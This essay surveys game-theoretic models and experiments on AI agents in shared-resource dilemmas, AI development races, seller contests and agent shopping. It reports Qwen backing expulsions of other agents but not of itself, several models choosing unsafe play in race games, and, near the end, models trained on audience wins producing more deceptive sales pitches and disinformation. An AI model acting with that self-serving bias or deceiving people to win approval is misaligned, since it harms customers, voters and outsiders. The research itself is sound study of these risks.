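In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds and could pass laws to limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. They wrote each proposed law as a short computer program, tested it and voted on it. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, and any agent that ran out of fish and savings dropped out permanently. Rehm tested eight models, with 40 runs per condition.

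When the lake could supply more than enough for all five agents, 75% of runs with lawmaking succeeded, meaning they lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs without it. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes, so it could be due to chance. In the harshest condition, the lake could sustain a catch of only 28 units per round, while the agents needed 35. There, 2.5% of runs succeeded with laws and none succeeded without them.

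Better foresight about fish can't remove that shortage. Unless the group has saved enough, someone has to leave or starve, and each agent would prefer that someone else did. This resembles the game of chicken. Agents often proposed laws to expel members, but across all conditions only 1.6% of those whose preview named a victim passed. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, backed the expulsion bills it proposed 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3% of the time when the preview named Qwen itself.

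Adding a common treasury of 100 units raised success in the harshest condition to 27.5%, and so did extended reasoning on its own. The agents mostly used the treasury to keep all five members alive, whereas every group that succeeded with extended reasoning reduced its membership. Rehm also had agents vote on two versions of one expulsion law. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only later and the preview showed no victim. A prediction based only on the law's eventual effects would have been the same for both versions.

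### Paying to prevent a shared loss

Some resources survive only if a group contributes enough to protect them. Agents that share a data centre, for example, might each have to pay towards backup power before a storm. Game theorists call this a *collective-risk dilemma*. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with six players who start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability p.

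Paying an equal share costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is better for the group when p is above 1/2. With p = 0.9, each player keeps 20 if all pay and 4 on average if none do. With p = 0.1, each still keeps 20 if all pay, but keeps 36 on average if none do.

Above 1/2, the game has good equilibria in which the group reaches the target exactly, such as the one with equal shares. Nobody paying remains an equilibrium, because one player can't reach the target alone. Unlike in the fishery, the threshold gives a player a strong reason to pay if the payment completes the target, and no reason if it makes no difference.

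Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and measured how much players paid and how often groups reached the target. When all six players used the same model, four of the five models paid about 20 units per player at every risk level above zero. At p = 0.1, each of these players gave up about 20 units to avoid an average loss of 4. Four models paid even when there was no risk. Human groups in the original experiment responded much more strongly to the level of risk. Half reached the target when p was 0.9, and none did when it was 0.1.

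Strong risk aversion could explain payments at p = 0.1, but not at p = 0. When the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini stopped paying almost entirely at p = 0, though they still paid about 20 units at p = 0.1. Under that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid much less at low risk than at high risk. Under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly say which strategy earned more at each risk level, yet their payments hardly changed with the risk.

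Groups of Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games. Each agent typically contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left the pool about 12 units short. Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in 11 of 30 games. In these mixed groups, the Qwen agent could leave the pool just 2 units short.

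Incentives don't explain that last missing payment, because an agent that has 22 units left and can complete the target by paying 2 gains from doing so whenever the risk is above about 9%. Huynh and colleagues found that Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't. Some mistakes may have come from poor arithmetic, since the agents had to add up the pool themselves. When every member plans to pay exactly its share, the group can miss the target if one agent bases its last payment on the round number instead of the pool. Groups of Claude or Grok agents paid more than the target required, so they could still reach it without that payment.

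## Race games: giving up safety for speed

In a race game, the first player to finish wins a prize, such as a new market or a technology that rivals can't match for years. Each player can move faster by taking more risk, so the players create the danger themselves, whereas in the collective-risk dilemma they decide how much to contribute to prevent a disaster.

### The first models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of a race to develop AI. In it, each team decides once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. A small example with the same trade-off shows how the danger can depend on the number of teams and on what they know about one another.

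Each of n teams has an ability between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins. With probability s, the winner's technology works and the winner earns 1. Otherwise the technology causes a disaster and the winner earns nothing. Losing teams also earn nothing.

Suppose the teams choose before they know anyone's ability, even their own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that raises its safety by a small amount ε gains ε/n, because its technology is more likely to work if it wins. But its chance of winning falls by about ε, which costs it εs. The gain and the loss are equal when

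s = 1/n.

Two teams choose 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80%.

If two teams know both abilities, the weaker team gives up all its safety, since it has no other way to win. To stay ahead, the stronger team must then keep its safety level no higher than its lead in ability. That lead is 1/3 on average, so the chance of a disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Information makes this race more dangerous, but it can make a race safer when rivals can react to what they learn.

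In 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues modelled the race as a series of rounds in which each developer chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. In the version that later experiments used, SAFE moves a developer forward by 1 step and UNSAFE by 1.5. Two rivals share a benefit of 4 in each round in proportion to their speed, and a safe developer gives up 1 for its precautions. Two safe developers get 4/2 − 1 = 1 each, and two unsafe ones get 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 and its rival gets 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. UNSAFE yields more in every round, whatever the rival does, so the only reason to avoid it is the risk of a disaster at the end.

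### From AI developers to firms that use agents

These models describe organisations that develop AI. To apply them to economies of AI agents, suppose two firms compete to become the main marketplace for some product. Each can let its AI agents sign up sellers and approve contracts without human review. Skipping review wins customers faster but raises the chance of a mistake that ruins the firm.

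The race model assumes that being first brings a lasting advantage. If customers can easily switch to a better marketplace later, the prize is small. The model also assumes that each firm can see how carefully its rival checks its agents, but firms rarely publish this information. The most doubtful assumption is that the firm itself bears the risk of its agents' mistakes. If those mistakes mostly harm customers or strangers, the firm's own risk may be close to zero even when the total risk is large.

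### How the level of danger changes the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned Han's model into a game that people could play for money. A race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players get 50 each. A winner who always chose UNSAFE has probability p of losing everything, including the earnings from earlier rounds. For a winner who chose UNSAFE in half the rounds, the probability is p/2. A player who finishes behind runs no risk.

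We first consider only players who make the same choice in every round. Two safe players each expect 9 × 1 + 50 = 59. A safe player who faces an unsafe one gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 and no prize. The table shows a player's expected payoff in all four cases.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

The same rules produce four different games, depending on where p falls relative to three thresholds. Both players being safe is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), that is, p ≥ 0.515. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, that is, p ≤ 0.921. Both players prefer both being safe to both being unsafe if 59 > 68(1 − p), that is, p > 0.132.

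| Danger p | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Both unsafe, which both players prefer |
| 0.30 | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | Both unsafe, though both would prefer safety |
| 0.60 | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 0.95 | 59 | 6.1 | 3.4 | Both safe |

When p is below 0.132, there is no coordination failure between the racers, because they prefer the unsafe outcome and only outsiders lose by it. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.132 and 0.515, and a stag hunt when p is between 0.515 and 0.921. In the stag hunt, a player who is deciding whether to be safe needs to be 68% sure that the other will be safe at p = 0.6, but only 3% sure at p = 0.9.

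The prize widens the range of p in which mutual unsafety is an equilibrium that leaves both racers worse off than mutual safety. The range is 0.50 to 0.70 without a prize and 0.13 to 0.92 with the prize of 100.

When players can also copy their rival's previous move, Fernández Domingos and Han find that always being safe is not an equilibrium at any danger level they tested. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can choose UNSAFE once and then copy the rival's safe moves. In a nine-round race, this player finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4 in total. Even at p = 0.9, the risk is only 0.9/9 = 10%, so the player expects to earn about 99, instead of 59 from always being safe.

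At p = 0.9, starting safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium strategy among the four compared. Someone who opens with UNSAFE against a player using it sets off alternating unsafe moves, and in a nine-round race expects 57.2, slightly less than 59. The strategy does well partly because of the rule that only winners run a risk. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player using it stays half a step behind and collects 16.6 in nine rounds without any danger. A firm would not have this protection if its own unchecked agents could ruin it even when it came second. The first table doesn't depend on that rule, because the only player who finishes behind there has been safe throughout.

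### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the decisions of 338 of the participants they recruited online. From the second round on, participants chose UNSAFE 64% of the time at p = 0.1 and 56% of the time at p = 0.6. The rate was also 56% at p = 0.9, even though raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the trust needed for safety in the two-strategy game from 68% to 3%.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance. They expected more safety at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.6, and they expected people's attitude to risk in gambles to influence how often they chose UNSAFE. The data supported neither prediction. In the p = 0.1 condition, which they added later, unsafe choices were significantly more common in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for the players' backgrounds. About 69% of the players in that condition came from South Africa, compared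 with 23% at p = 0.6 and 43% at p = 0.9.

The rival's previous move mattered more. In one exploratory regression, the odds that a player chose UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. One unsafe move could therefore provoke others, as it does between players who copy each other. In the type of regression the researchers had planned beforehand, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

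The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen SAFE, those further behind were more likely to switch to UNSAFE, but this effect was statistically significant only when the regression included players' first moves. In a simpler regression, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The effect of being behind is hard to separate from players' habits, because people who often choose UNSAFE also tend to get ahead.

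### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with language models. Copies of the same model played against each other. The table shows how often five of the models chose UNSAFE, next to the human figures from the second round on.

| Player | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
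| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models chose UNSAFE less often as the danger rose, but they still chose it more than half the time at p = 0.9. Two copies that always chose UNSAFE at that risk would each have an expected payoff of 6.8, compared with 59 if both always played safe. GPT-5-nano mostly played safe even at p = 0.1, where two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones.

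Claude Opus 5 came closest to what the two-strategy game predicts. It chose UNSAFE almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. Its UNSAFE rate averaged 33% over the first five rounds, which suggests that it was mostly safe at p = 0.6 as well. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22%.

Each model also behaved much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the players' moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. A race between copies of one model may therefore be consistently safe or consistently reckless, depending on which model the firms use.

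When the prompt described a company's executive as willing to take risks instead of averse to them, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3 Flash, this had a larger effect than raising the chance of losing everything from 10% to 90%. Among people, attitudes to risk measured before the race had almost no relation to how they played. A firm that tells its agent to be bold may therefore get far more risk-taking than it would from a bold employee.

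It isn't clear that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. They didn't give this test to the seven models they compared with people, so they can't tell whether those models weighed the danger or just reacted to words like "unsafe".

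The rate of UNSAFE choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. But adding players also changes the payoffs, because all players share the same benefit of 4 per round. If all five players in a race are safe, each gets 4/5 − 1 = −0.2. These results therefore can't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

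### When one accident hurts every rival

So far each racer has risked only its own payoff, but an accident at one firm can also ruin its competitors. For instance, if one company's trading agents caused a spectacular failure, banks might refuse payments from all agents.

Suppose that in the race above, a winner's accident destroys what both players have earned. A safe player who faces an unsafe one then gets 5.4(1 − p) instead of 5.4. If the risk of an accident is the same whether one player or both are unsafe, two unsafe players still get 68(1 − p) each. This is more than 5.4(1 − p) at every p below 1, because a player who switches to safety alone gives up the prize and still faces the same risk. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to be unsafe, however high the risk.

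If each unsafe player adds a separate danger, the payoff from mutual unsafety falls to 68(1 − p)². Unsafe play is still an equilibrium only up to p = 0.921, as before, because a player who holds back removes one of the two sources of danger. When the danger is shared, whether unsafe play is an equilibrium therefore depends heavily on how much of the danger one player can remove alone.

### Rivals that can see and answer each other

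*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that continuously choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment.

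Pacing means advancing at speed g, as fast as safety improves. Whether firms do it depends on three rates. A firm's profit grows at rate α from its own development at full speed and falls at rate β from its rival's. Once capability is ahead of safety, disasters occur at a hazard rate λ.

Take α = 30%, β = 20%, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15%, all per year, and let λ be the same however far ahead the leader is. If both firms race, their profits grow by 30 − 20 = 10% a year until disaster strikes. If both pace, profits grow by 5% a year without danger. In multiples of current annual profit, each firm is worth

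racing: 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ)
pacing: 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10.

Both firms do better by racing together if λ is below 5%. In general, the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the growth the firms give up by pacing together. Below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level at the edge of safety can't sustain permanent pacing.

A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, because it doesn't have the benefit of the rival slowing down too. The loss is then (1 − g)α, or 15% a year in the example. If λ is above 15%, a leader would still do better to slow down for a while and avoid the danger, even if its rival always races. Pacing is then an equilibrium, and racing at all times no longer is one.

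When λ is between 5% and 15%, both pacing and racing are equilibria. At λ = 10%, each firm is worth 10 if both pace and about 6.7 if both race, but neither can get the other to pace just by slowing down. As in a stag hunt, firms may race because each expects the other to.

When λ is low, the firms' interests conflict with everyone else's. At λ = 3%, firms prefer to race because it makes each of them worth 12.5 instead of 10, but 20 years of racing carries about a 45% chance of disaster. Similarly, in the experiment at p = 0.1, both racers prefer to be unsafe and only outsiders have reason to object.

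Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe for outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, two firms that take turns at risky development can both earn more than they would by pacing. The example with λ = 10% meets those conditions.

Pacing also has to start early enough. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that is slightly beyond the safe level pauses while its rival catches up. If the leader is already far beyond that level, it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

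### What happens if progress is hidden

Firms can pace only if each would notice the other speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider developers that keep each new model secret for a fixed time before releasing it. The firms pace as long as every released model is consistent with pacing, and race forever once one is not. During the delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead that its rival doesn't see.

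With the earlier numbers, the formula implies that pacing works at λ = 6% only if the delay is at most about one year. At λ = 10%, the delay can be almost six years, because racing then does more harm to the cheater too. This version of the model assumes that hidden AI models are harmless until release, so it leaves out accidents inside the developer's own systems.

In this model, information about rivals supports safety, whereas in the small race between teams it increased the danger. Knowing that a rival was close gave the stronger team a reason to cut its safety margin, and because the teams decided only once, nobody could respond later. When firms can respond, this information makes cheating less profitable. A rule that makes firms reveal how capable their agents are could therefore improve safety in a long rivalry but reduce it in a single contest for one contract.

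### Labs that each set their own pace

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion for AI labs that can't respond to one another. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. All labs add to a common danger, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Delay helps because safety research has more time to reduce the danger.

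Let V be the reduction in cumulative danger if all N labs take one month longer. A lab that slows down alone gets only V/N of this reduction. It also loses r, the monthly discount rate, and part of its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. If π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, the lost month costs κπ(N − 1)/N in prize chances. Labs therefore race up to the point where V/N equals r plus this loss, or

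V = Nr + κπ(N − 1).

If the labs chose one pace together, the prize would go to one of them anyway, and they would stop where V = r.

Gan models three labs, with r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a racing lab slows down only if an extra month reduces cumulative danger by at least 8.25 percentage points. For the three labs together, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. The next table shows the outcome for the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top experts in every field.

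| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common pace, chosen for the labs' joint benefit | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the contest for the prize, though how much depends on whether this is done before or after each lab takes full account of the danger from its own research. If labs take full account of that danger but still compete for the prize, the chance of catastrophe is 33%. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65% of the gap between racing and a common pace.

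These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strongly speed would have to affect the prize for such a race to make sense, not that labs do race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average contribution falls to 44%.

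In this model, publishing every finding immediately would have the same effect on speed as a common pace. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger at a frontier they all share, so each would have to take all of that danger into account. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave much out, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### Where the models disagree

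Models disagree about how the number of rivals affects the race. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a one-time choice and, according to Gan, finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Gan instead assumes that each new lab adds its own computing power. If each also adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total danger still rises in the cases he calculated.

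The models also give different results when the danger is great. Fudenberg and Koh find that constant racing is then ruled out, while Gan's labs race at a 75% chance of catastrophe. One reason is that the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce all of the danger until its rival catches up, whereas each of Gan's three labs can reduce only its own third. The other is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward a rival's restraint by holding back too, while Gan's labs choose before they see what the others do.

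| Model | Source of the danger | Can rivals respond? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-strategy race in the experiment | A winner's own unsafe choices | No | Racing below p = 0.515, either outcome up to 0.921, safety above |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader's distance beyond safety | Yes | Racing at low hazard, either at medium hazard, pacing at high hazard |
| Gan | All labs' research added together | No | Faster development than the labs would choose jointly |

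For firms that use AI agents, the source of the danger is probably the easiest of these features to check. If only one marketplace has agents large enough to cause a general failure, it resembles the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a hundred shops have agents that each add a little to the danger, the shops resemble Gan's labs, and each has very little reason to slow down alone. Both models assume losses severe enough to destroy a firm's future. The incentive to hold back would be much weaker for an ordinary failure that closes a market for a week.

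### The calls for pacing and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow AI progress so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. An open letter with more than 1,300 signatures urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

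Whether such statements matter depends on the game. If both racing and pacing are equilibria, firms that publicly announce a preference for pacing may change what their rivals expect, which would make pacing possible without enforcement. If racing is the only equilibrium, a leader can endorse pacing and still race. Support for pacing from all the main rivals is consistent with either case, and using the models to tell which one applies requires an estimate of the hazard.

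On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised several layers of safety checks, including audits, but Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains as much from speed as it did before.

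Audits can still reduce the danger if they make labs work harder on safety. Gan calculates that if every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also coordinated their speed, the chance would be 4%.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that faster safety progress can discourage racing, because firms that pace give up less growth. Gan's labs, by contrast, hurry more when safety work has made every speed less dangerous. In the Fudenberg and Koh example above, if safety improved at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two cutoffs would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. At λ = 10%, always racing would then no longer be an equilibrium.

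The accord's audits could also support pacing if they reveal progress to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators track what developers are building before release, which would shorten the time a firm can cheat without being detected. An auditor who checks safety measures and reports only to the audited company would not shorten that time.

In Gan's model, a pledge by a single lab would achieve much less than a common rule. The other labs might slow down a little or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. Near the racing equilibrium with N labs, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, which is three times for three labs and eight times for four.

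Critics of pacing worry that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits, and the models don't rule this out. Pacing raises both firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's example when λ is above 5%, and Gan's common pace maximises the value of the labs. Gan leaves out what customers lose when better AI arrives four years later, which makes the common pace look better for society than it is. Gan also leaves out what people outside the labs lose in a catastrophe, which makes the common pace look worse than it is.

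If a leading developer paused, its rivals' first reaction would be hard to interpret. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader, then slows down. Until it catches up, it behaves the same way as a follower that intends to keep racing forever.

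## Contests between sellers for speed and attention

Sellers also compete for each sale by answering faster or getting noticed, and they mostly give up money rather than safety to do so. Economists model this as a *contest*, in which rivals put in effort to win a prize and the losers don't get their effort back. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock, whose work of 1967 and 1974 began the literature on it, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018).

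### How rivals use up the prize

Let N sellers compete for a prize V, such as the profit on a large order. Seller i spends xᵢ, and all the sellers together spend X. Seller i wins with probability xᵢ/X, as if each dollar bought one lottery ticket, so its expected gain is

Vxᵢ/X − xᵢ.

One more dollar raises the seller's chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X². The seller stops when that dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which means V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. Identical sellers each spend X/N, and this gives

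X = V(N − 1)/N.

For a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| Rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

This is a social dilemma. If two rivals agreed to spend only 1 each, each would expect to gain 49 instead of 25. But either could then spend 9, win 90% of the time and expect to gain 81.

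Economists call the share of a prize's value that rivals spend competing for it *rent dissipation*. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in Tullock's model this share doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so doubling the prize doubles the spending. Spending stays the same when effort gets cheaper. If AI lets sellers write ten advertisements for the price of one, they write ten times as many.

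Other rules can make rivals spend more. *Optimal Sequential Contests* shows that when rivals move one after another, a few of them together spend almost the full value of the prize. If the highest spender always wins, even two rivals together spend the full value on average. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one rival picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random. If the other spends x, it wins with probability x/100, so its expected winnings equal its spending. In equilibrium, both choose at random and spend 50 each on average. A market in which the fastest seller always gets the sale is closer to this case than to a lottery. However, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals never spend the full value of the prize in a contest made up of several battles.

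Whether the spending is wasted depends on what it buys. If each dollar of effort gives customers something worth b dollars, the contest changes the combined position of sellers and customers by

(b − 1)V(N − 1)/N.

The net effect of a contest between sellers depends on b, the value customers get from each dollar the sellers spend competing. Suppose ten sellers spend a total of $90 competing for a prize of $100. If they spend it on replying a little faster than anyone needs, b = 0 and the $90 is wasted. If they spend it on free samples worth what they cost, b = 1 and the $90 is transferred to customers. If they spend it on product improvements worth $1.50 to customers per dollar, b = 1.5 and the contest creates a net gain of $45. False claims make b negative, because customers lose on top of what the sellers spend.

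### The speed race in stock trading

Budish, Cramton and Shim analyse a wasteful contest in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Stock exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering a share at $100.00 when public news raises its value to $100.10. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer, while other traders try to buy the share first. They all have the same news, so whoever's message reaches the exchange first gets the 10 cents.

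Budish and colleagues found that competition raised the speed a trader needed to catch such opportunities but didn't make them smaller or rarer. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015) cites a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York, which a private company finished in 2010. A trader who pays for a faster connection takes profits from the others, but when they all pay, none gains. Ordinary investors pay too, because dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover what they lose to faster traders.

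Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and execute them together at a single price, for example every tenth of a second. On an ordinary exchange, a trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than the dealer gets the share every time. In this kind of batch auction, the dealer usually has time to withdraw the offer before the auction. The faster trader benefits only if the news breaks in the last tenth of a millisecond, which happens one time in a thousand. Even then, if several traders want the share, it goes to the highest bidder, which pushes the price towards $100.10. The prize for being faster is therefore smaller, and since spending in a Tullock contest is a fixed fraction of the prize, spending on speed should also fall.

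In comments to the US derivatives regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim said that batch auctions would remove traders' incentive to sacrifice the robustness of their code for speed, the same trade-off that firms make in a safety race. Romero reports that defenders of fast trading reply that it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. Both sides can be partly right, because reacting within a second may help investors even if reacting a millisecond sooner doesn't. Batch auctions still reward traders for reacting before the next auction.

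### When buying agents take the first offer

AI agents that shop for people can create a similar prize for speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A purchase had value only if it included every item and feature the customer wanted, and the agent's task was to find the cheapest such purchase.

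When the search tool gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But in a separate test, the agents took the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never took the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors (60% against 13.3%). The strongest models' choices depended on when an offer arrived and hardly at all on the order of the search results.

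Suppose two sellers could each earn $10 on a sale, and the buyer's agent takes the first offer 90% of the time. The first to answer can expect $9 and the second $1, so being first is worth $8. In a Tullock contest for that $8, the two sellers together spend $4 on speed for every sale. Neither gains much by cutting its price, because the slower seller's discount usually comes too late and the faster seller would have made the sale anyway. If the agent waited for both offers and compared them, as in a batch auction, the advantage of being first would disappear and a lower price could win the sale.

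Bansal and colleagues expect an arms race in response times, but their experiment doesn't show one, because the businesses couldn't learn from earlier sales or invest in speed. The acceptance rates also don't measure how much worse the first offer was. Indirect evidence suggests that haste leaves customers worse off. When agents got 100 search results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

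Agents choose more carefully when they see the options side by side. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels in 3,600 tasks based on 179 real New York properties. Five small or older models picked the option listed first at least 88% of the time. The other 23 took account of the hotels' features, though two of them hardly responded to price. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A hotel's best way to compete therefore depends on which model is booking.

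Coming first may still be an advantage even when buyers wait for all the offers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers are strongly biased towards the first option. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), where language models trade with one another, the first offer also anchors the other side's opening offers. A fast seller may therefore influence the price as well as who gets the sale.

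### Models trained to win customers, voters and likes

Sellers can also compete through what they say. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

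El and Zou had a model write two messages for each product, candidate or article, and an audience of 20 characters simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Training reinforced false claims whenever they appeared in a winning message, although it didn't reward falsehood itself. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

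The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, whereas the increases in bad behaviour are relative to rates that were often low. The sales and election figures also combine results from different trained models. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive pitches, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive pitches came from another version that gained 5.9 points. In the election figures, the gain came from Llama and the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen. For the models trained with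 text feedback, the next table pairs each gain with the same model's change in bad behaviour.

| Flaw measured | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Flawed messages before training | Flawed messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
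| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

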